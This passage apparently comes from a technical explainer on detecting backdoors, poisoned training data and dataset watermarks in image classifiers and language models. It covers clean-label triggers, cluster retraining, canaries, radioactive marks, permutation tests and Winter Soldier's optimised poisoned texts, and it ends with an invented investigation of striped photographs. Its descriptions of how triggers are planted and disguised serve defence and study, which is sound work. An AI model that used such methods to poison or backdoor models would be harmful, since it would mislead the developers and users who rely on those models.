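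| Artefact | Matches the label | Belongs to the next class | Random class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if the network uses only the artefact | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Blur | 93.17% | 6.38% | 14.88% |
| One changed pixel | 86.33% | 0.86% | 12.41% |
| Autoregressive noise | 100% | 0% | 10.40% |
| Grid of patches | 99.99% | 0.25% | 10.42% |

The network was using the particular blur to choose a class. Its accuracy fell to 6.38% on test images with mismatched blurs, compared with 23.25% on test images without any blur. The high score with matching blurs would not show this by itself, because a network trained on blurred images might do better on any blurred images.

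The random column is a check on the other two. A random blur matches the label one time in ten, so accuracy should be about 0.1 × 93.17% + 0.9 × 6.38%, or 15.1%, which is close to the measured 14.88%. For the single pixel, the same calculation gives 9.4%, three percentage points below the measured value. Some wrong pixels apparently cause errors less reliably than the next class's pixel does.

A backdoor's attack success rate is already measured by such a transplant. A transplant also needs decoys, which are other patterns of the same type to compare against. In *Radioactive data*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020) blended a random noise pattern into the training images of one class. The trained network was more confident on images with the pattern about 90% of the time, but any other noise of the same type had the same effect, so the result could not show that the network had trained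 on that particular pattern.

A successful transplant shows that the model relies on a pattern, but it doesn't show that anyone planted the pattern. Transplanting the tennis ball that Khaddaj and colleagues added to ImageNet pictures would also succeed.

### Removing the artefact from training

Kim and Sandoval-Segura also tried to undo the blurs. During training, they sharpened each image by a random amount and then removed its finest detail, keeping the lowest 30% of spatial frequencies. Accuracy on clean test images rose from 23.25% to 78.53%, compared with 94.34% for a network trained on clean images. This treatment therefore removes whatever caused most of the loss in accuracy.

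The 16-point shortfall may remain because some of the blur survived or because the treatment destroyed detail that the network needed. Applying the same treatment to clean training images would distinguish between these explanations. If accuracy also fell to about 79%, the treatment would explain the shortfall.

A failed removal is weaker evidence than a successful one. Random sharpening alone raised accuracy to only 29.01%, and removing fine detail alone raised it to 37.48%. Someone who tried only sharpening might have wrongly concluded that the blur was not responsible.

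A small backdoor produces hardly any gap between training and held-out loss, so the developer has to measure the attack success rate instead. This rate should fall after the developer removes the suspect examples and retrains the model. Measuring it requires knowing the trigger, or at least having a good candidate for it.

### Retraining on one cluster at a time

A developer who has no particular artefact in mind can divide the training data into groups and test the effect of each group. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) does this for classifiers that separate malicious network traffic or files from harmless ones. In the clean-label backdoor attacks it studies, the attacker places a trigger only on harmless training examples, which makes the classifier accept malicious inputs that carry the trigger.

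An effective trigger has to use features that matter to the classifier. Severi and colleagues therefore keep only the most important features, such as 4 out of about 1,100 for network traffic, and cluster the harmless examples by their values on those features. Poisoned examples share the trigger's values, so they tend to fall in the same cluster. The method assumes that the largest cluster, C_0, is clean, and that the malicious examples are clean because the attacker cannot change labels.

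It then builds a matrix of losses. The first row gives a model's loss on each cluster j after training on C_0 and the malicious examples. Each later row i gives the losses on the same clusters for a model also trained on cluster i.

In an example with botnet traffic, Severi and colleagues examined the 20 clusters, out of about 700, with the highest losses in the first row. One of these, cluster 11, contained the poison. Its loss stayed high in nearly every row and fell only when the training data included cluster 11, because examples from other clusters taught the model almost nothing about the trigger.

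This pattern identifies a group that has little in common with the rest of the data, and a rare but genuine kind of traffic might look the same. The matrix is also expensive, since it takes one model per cluster and some of the experiments had more than 1,000 clusters. Severi and colleagues describe it as often effective but base their main tests on a cheaper procedure:

1. Train a model on C_0 and the malicious examples.
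2. Add the 5% of clusters on which the model has the lowest loss, and retrain.
3. Repeat until the training set includes 80% of the clusters, then discard the rest.

On network traffic, with between 0.1% and 5% of the data poisoned, this method reduced average attack success rates from between 51% and 88% to at most 6.45%. The cleaned models wrongly flagged at most 0.21% of harmless traffic as malicious. On malware, attack success fell from between 25% and 99% to between 6% and 21%, and the cleaned models wrongly flagged about 2% of harmless files. The method missed more poisoned data when the attacker used a trigger designed to resemble ordinary data, though such triggers also worked less well.

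Like BaDLoss, the procedure discards data whether or not any of it is poisoned. A variant looks for clusters whose loss drops unusually far once the model has trained on them. With 2% of the malware data poisoned, the variant lowered attack success to 6.38%, compared with 20.98% for the fixed cut-off. But attack success remained relatively high on network traffic.

Severi and colleagues also tried to repair suspect examples by overwriting their most important features with values from clean examples. In the same malware test, the attack succeeded more often after this repair (68.18%) than with no defence (59.42%). An attacker who knows about the method could build the trigger partly from unimportant features, which would scatter the poison over many clusters but weaken the attack somewhat.

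### Marks chosen at random

None of these experiments measures how often a clean model would give the same result by chance. Estimating that requires knowing how the model would behave under the null hypothesis that it was never trained on the suspect data. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that this is impossible for arbitrary data and a large commercial model, because outsiders cannot retrain the model without the data.

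Comparing the data with similar unseen text does not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling drew the name "Harry Potter" at random and that a developer removed every extract of the books from the training data. The model would probably still have a lower loss on the real text than on a copy that uses the name "Leo Osborne" instead, because many other web pages mention Harry Potter.

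A meaningless mark avoids this difficulty if its owner chooses it at random and nobody else writes about it. If the owner picks one mark from N equally likely possibilities and the model never trained on it, the chance that its loss is among the k lowest of the N is at most k/N, for any model and training method.

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, used such marks to measure how much language models memorise. They call them canaries, after the birds that miners once took underground to warn them of gas. One canary was the sentence "The random number is 281265017", whose nine digits they chose at random and inserted into a collection of financial news. After training, they ranked all the billion possible versions of the sentence by how probable the model found them. They define

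exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the inserted one)

The inserted number ranked first, so its exposure was log₂(10⁹), or about 30. The second-ranked number differed from it by a single digit and was about 15 times less probable under the model. Canaries that are absent from the training data have a median exposure of 1.

The average loss curves did not show this memorisation. In a run on a small sample of the same news, held-out loss was lowest at epoch 10, and exposure rose until then and stopped rising. A developer who ended training at that epoch would have kept a model that had memorised the canary. In another experiment, two models with nearly identical accuracy memorised a canary to very different degrees.

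Canaries can also show how many copies it takes for a model to memorise something. Carlini and colleagues tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, which trains on billions of word sequences. They found no sign of memorisation for the rarest canaries. With 10,000 copies, exposure reached only 10, which puts the canary in the top thousandth of the possibilities.

Researchers still use the exposure measure. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) ranks planted codes in fine-tuned language models to find memorisation too weak to appear in the models' output, and *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) applies exposure to models that predict people's movements. *Hubble* (2025) describes a larger experiment, which trains language models on texts inserted 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times and leaves other texts out for comparison. The insertions replaced 0.08% of the tokens in a training set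 of 100 billion tokens and 0.016% in one of 500 billion.

### Radioactive data

Sablayrolles and colleagues developed a more reliable mark for images after their noise pattern failed. For each class, they chose a random direction in a network's internal representation of images. They then changed the pixels of some training images imperceptibly, so that the images' representations shifted in their class's direction. The labels stayed correct.

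A network that trains on these images tends to adjust its final weights for the class towards the chosen direction. The test measures the cosine of the angle between the weights and that direction, which is 1 if they point the same way. For a network that never saw the marks, the cosine has a known distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions. With 512 dimensions the standard deviation is 0.044, so a cosine of 0.2 would be very unlikely by chance.

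With marks on 1% of ImageNet's training images, this test gave a p-value of about 0.0001, meaning that a network trained without the marks would give a result at least this extreme about once in 10,000 tries. Accuracy barely changed. Without random cropping during training, which seems to help the network learn the mark, the p-value rose to about 0.2. Two public models trained without the marks gave p-values of 0.15 and 0.51.

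The same paper includes a test that uses only losses, for cases where the weights are not available. It checks whether the model's loss is lower on marked images than on the same images without marks. The test worked only when at least about 20% of the training images were marked. Below that, the loss was higher on the marked images, perhaps because the marks make an image slightly harder to classify. Comparing two average losses required about 20 times as much marked data as a test aimed at the mark itself.

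### A permutation test on a planted string

Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, designed a test for authors who want to know whether a language model has trained on their documents. It uses losses but compares them with the right alternatives. Suppose an author draws a string of 80 random characters and adds it to 250 web pages before publishing them. The author can later test a model as follows:

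1. Draw 999 more strings in the same way, and never publish them.
2. Compute the model's average loss on each of the 1,000 strings.
3. Sort the losses from lowest to highest and find the rank r of the published string.
4. Calculate p = r/1,000.

Suppose the unpublished strings have losses between 4.88 and 5.53 nats per token and the published string has a loss of 4.80. The published string's rank is 1, so p = 0.001. If 12 unpublished strings had lower losses, its rank would be 13 and p would be 0.013.

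If the model never saw the pages, the published string is as likely as any of the other 999 to have the lowest loss. The test needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, and it doesn't matter whether random strings are hard for the model, because all 1,000 are equally hard. But with 999 alternatives, the p-value can't be lower than 0.001. To get a lower p-value, the author has to draw more strings or assume a distribution. If the losses above had a mean of 5.20 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the published string would be four standard deviations below the mean, and the p-value under a normal distribution would be about 0.00003.

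Wei and colleagues trained small language models to see what makes the test more sensitive. Adding the string to more documents lowered its loss, though only slightly beyond about 200 documents. Longer strings also helped, because averaging over more characters reduces chance variation between strings. The string was harder to detect with larger training sets and easier to detect with larger models.

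They also tested BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, using marks that nobody had planted for the test. These were hashes, random-looking codes that programs calculate from files, and BLOOM's training data contains many of them. The test reliably detected hashes that occurred at least about 90 times, and some of the longest gave extremely strong results after only 12 occurrences. Ninety copies of a 128-character hash are fewer than 12,000 characters in a collection of 341 billion tokens, far too little to affect the average training loss.

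The test has full power only if the alternatives are truly unseen. Wei and colleagues also tried a mark that replaces letters with lookalikes from other alphabets. When several authors marked their documents this way, the model learned many of the possible substitutions, so its loss on the unpublished alternatives also fell and the real marks stood out less.

### Recent variants

In *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection*, Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2026) hide the mark in the choice of words. A language model paraphrases the documents, using a secret key to favour certain words, and the owner later tests whether the suspect model is biased towards the same words. Standard formulas for the p-value proved unreliable, so they rank the real key against random keys, as in the example above.

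Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that a single key can score systematically high on models that never trained on it. The false positive rate is correct on average over randomly drawn keys, but an owner who draws such a key may get misleading results from many models. Using several independent keys would reduce this risk.

In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) plant what amounts to a harmless artefact. They choose 250 random pairs of common words and edit the documents so that the words in each pair appear together more often. They then have the suspect model generate 20,000 short texts and check whether the chosen pairs appear together more often than other pairs. The test doesn't require access to the model's losses. At a 5% false positive rate, it detected the mark in 58 of 60 fine-tuned models, compared with 36 for the next best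 method that uses only generated text.

The mark does not have to appear in the training data. In *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026), the owner draws a secret prompt and a secret response at random, then uses an optimisation procedure to write 64 poisoned texts that contain neither. The procedure chooses words so that training on the texts changes a model's parameters in nearly the same direction as training on the secret pair.

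The test gives the model the secret prompt and counts how many tokens of the secret response are among its top ℓ predictions. If the model wasn't trained on the poison and its vocabulary has V tokens, each response token has probability ℓ/V of being among them. With ℓ = 20 and V = 49,136, this is about 0.0004, so the chance that all five tokens of a response are among the top 20 is about 10⁻¹⁷. In a test with four secrets, the p-value was about 10⁻⁵⁵ for a model with 1.4 billion parameters, although less than 0.005% of its training tokens were poisoned. The model scored about the same as a clean model on standard benchmarks.

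This also limits removal experiments, because a developer who discovered the secret response and deleted every document containing it would remove none of the poisoned texts. However, Bouaziz and colleagues did not try to disguise their poisoned texts, and they found that a filter for low-quality or unpredictable text can remove them.

### Why an unknown trigger is different

All these tests depend on the owner who planted the mark knowing what it is, having drawn it at random and being able to draw others in the same way. Someone looking for an attacker's trigger does not know what it is, and the attacker probably did not choose it at random, so there is no set of equally likely alternatives to compare it with. If the trigger is an ordinary phrase, its loss will be lower than that of random strings in any model.

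Searching for the trigger before testing it can also make the p-value misleading. Suppose a defender tries 1,000 strings on a clean model, picks the one with the lowest loss and compares it with the other 999. The chosen string will always rank first, so its apparent p-value of 0.001 is not evidence of poisoning. With 24,000 candidates, as in the tests by Hughes and colleagues, about 24 would reach p = 0.001 by chance. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%, the defender would need a threshold of about 0.000002 for each candidate.

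A defender can search for a trigger on one set of inputs, then test the best candidate on fresh inputs alongside decoys of the same kind. This test shows whether the effect is real and specific to the candidate, but not whether anyone planted the trigger.

### An inquiry into one suspicious gap

In this invented example, a company buys 50,000 photographs from several contributors, divided equally among ten classes, and trains a classifier on them. The reported training loss is 0.05 nats. The loss is 1.60 nats on the company's trusted held-out set, which contains 10,000 photographs it took itself. The company starts with the checks that take the least effort and leaves retraining until late.

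1. **Measure again.** The company recalculates both losses with the same saved model, in evaluation mode and without augmentation. They are 0.04 and 1.58, so the gap is 1.54 nats and the measurement did not create it. If the gap had shrunk to 0.1, the inquiry could have ended here.

2. **Add a same-source held-out set.** After removing near-copies of training images, the loss on this set is 0.20. Memorisation therefore accounts for 0.16 nats and a mismatch between the two sources for 1.38. A same-source loss of 1.5 would instead have pointed to memorisation, and the company would have tried fewer epochs or more data.

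3. **Test a model trained on other, clean data.** Its loss is 0.25 on the purchased photographs and 0.35 on the trusted ones. The trusted set is slightly harder, but that explains only about 0.10 nats. The purchased photographs could still be too narrow in some innocent way, like the internet pictures in Ng's cat detector.

4. **Split the losses by class and contributor.** On the trusted set, eight classes have a loss of 0.35, while ships and trucks have a loss of 6.5. This rules out a shift that affects the whole dataset equally. One contributor supplied all the ships and trucks, and a close look at those photographs reveals faint stripes, at one angle for ships and another for trucks.

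5. **Move the stripes.** The company adds the ship stripes to trusted photographs of the other nine classes, and the model labels 94% of them as ships. It then tries 999 decoy patterns of the same strength at random angles and spacings, and none has nearly as large an effect. The model therefore relies on these particular stripes. The rank of 1 in 1,000 is not a p-value for tampering, because the company chose the pattern after seeing the data. If the stripes had made no difference, the company would have looked for something else that the contributor's photographs share, such as the same harbour in every picture of a ship.

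6. **Remove the stripes.** The company filters the stripes out of the training photographs and retrains with three different random starting points. It applies the filter to all ten classes, so that the filter itself does not become a clue. The trusted loss falls to about 0.40 and the same-source loss is 0.28. The mismatch is now 0.12 nats, close to the 0.10 that the clean model showed, which leaves little room for a second large artefact. Buying new photographs of ships and trucks might also have closed the gap, but it would have changed much more than the stripes.

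7. **Trace the stripes to their source.** The company asks the contributor for the original files. If the originals have the same stripes, a camera or scanner may have produced them, perhaps with different settings for each batch. If they do not, someone or some program added the stripes later. A different angle for each class is suspicious, but a program that processed each folder separately could have caused that too.

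These checks could all miss a white square on 500 photographs. A detector based on individual loss trajectories might find it, but the company could first test the detector by planting its own trigger on 500 photographs in a copy of the dataset and checking whether it finds them. If the detector misses most of them, its failure to find anything in the original dataset would be very little evidence that the dataset is clean.
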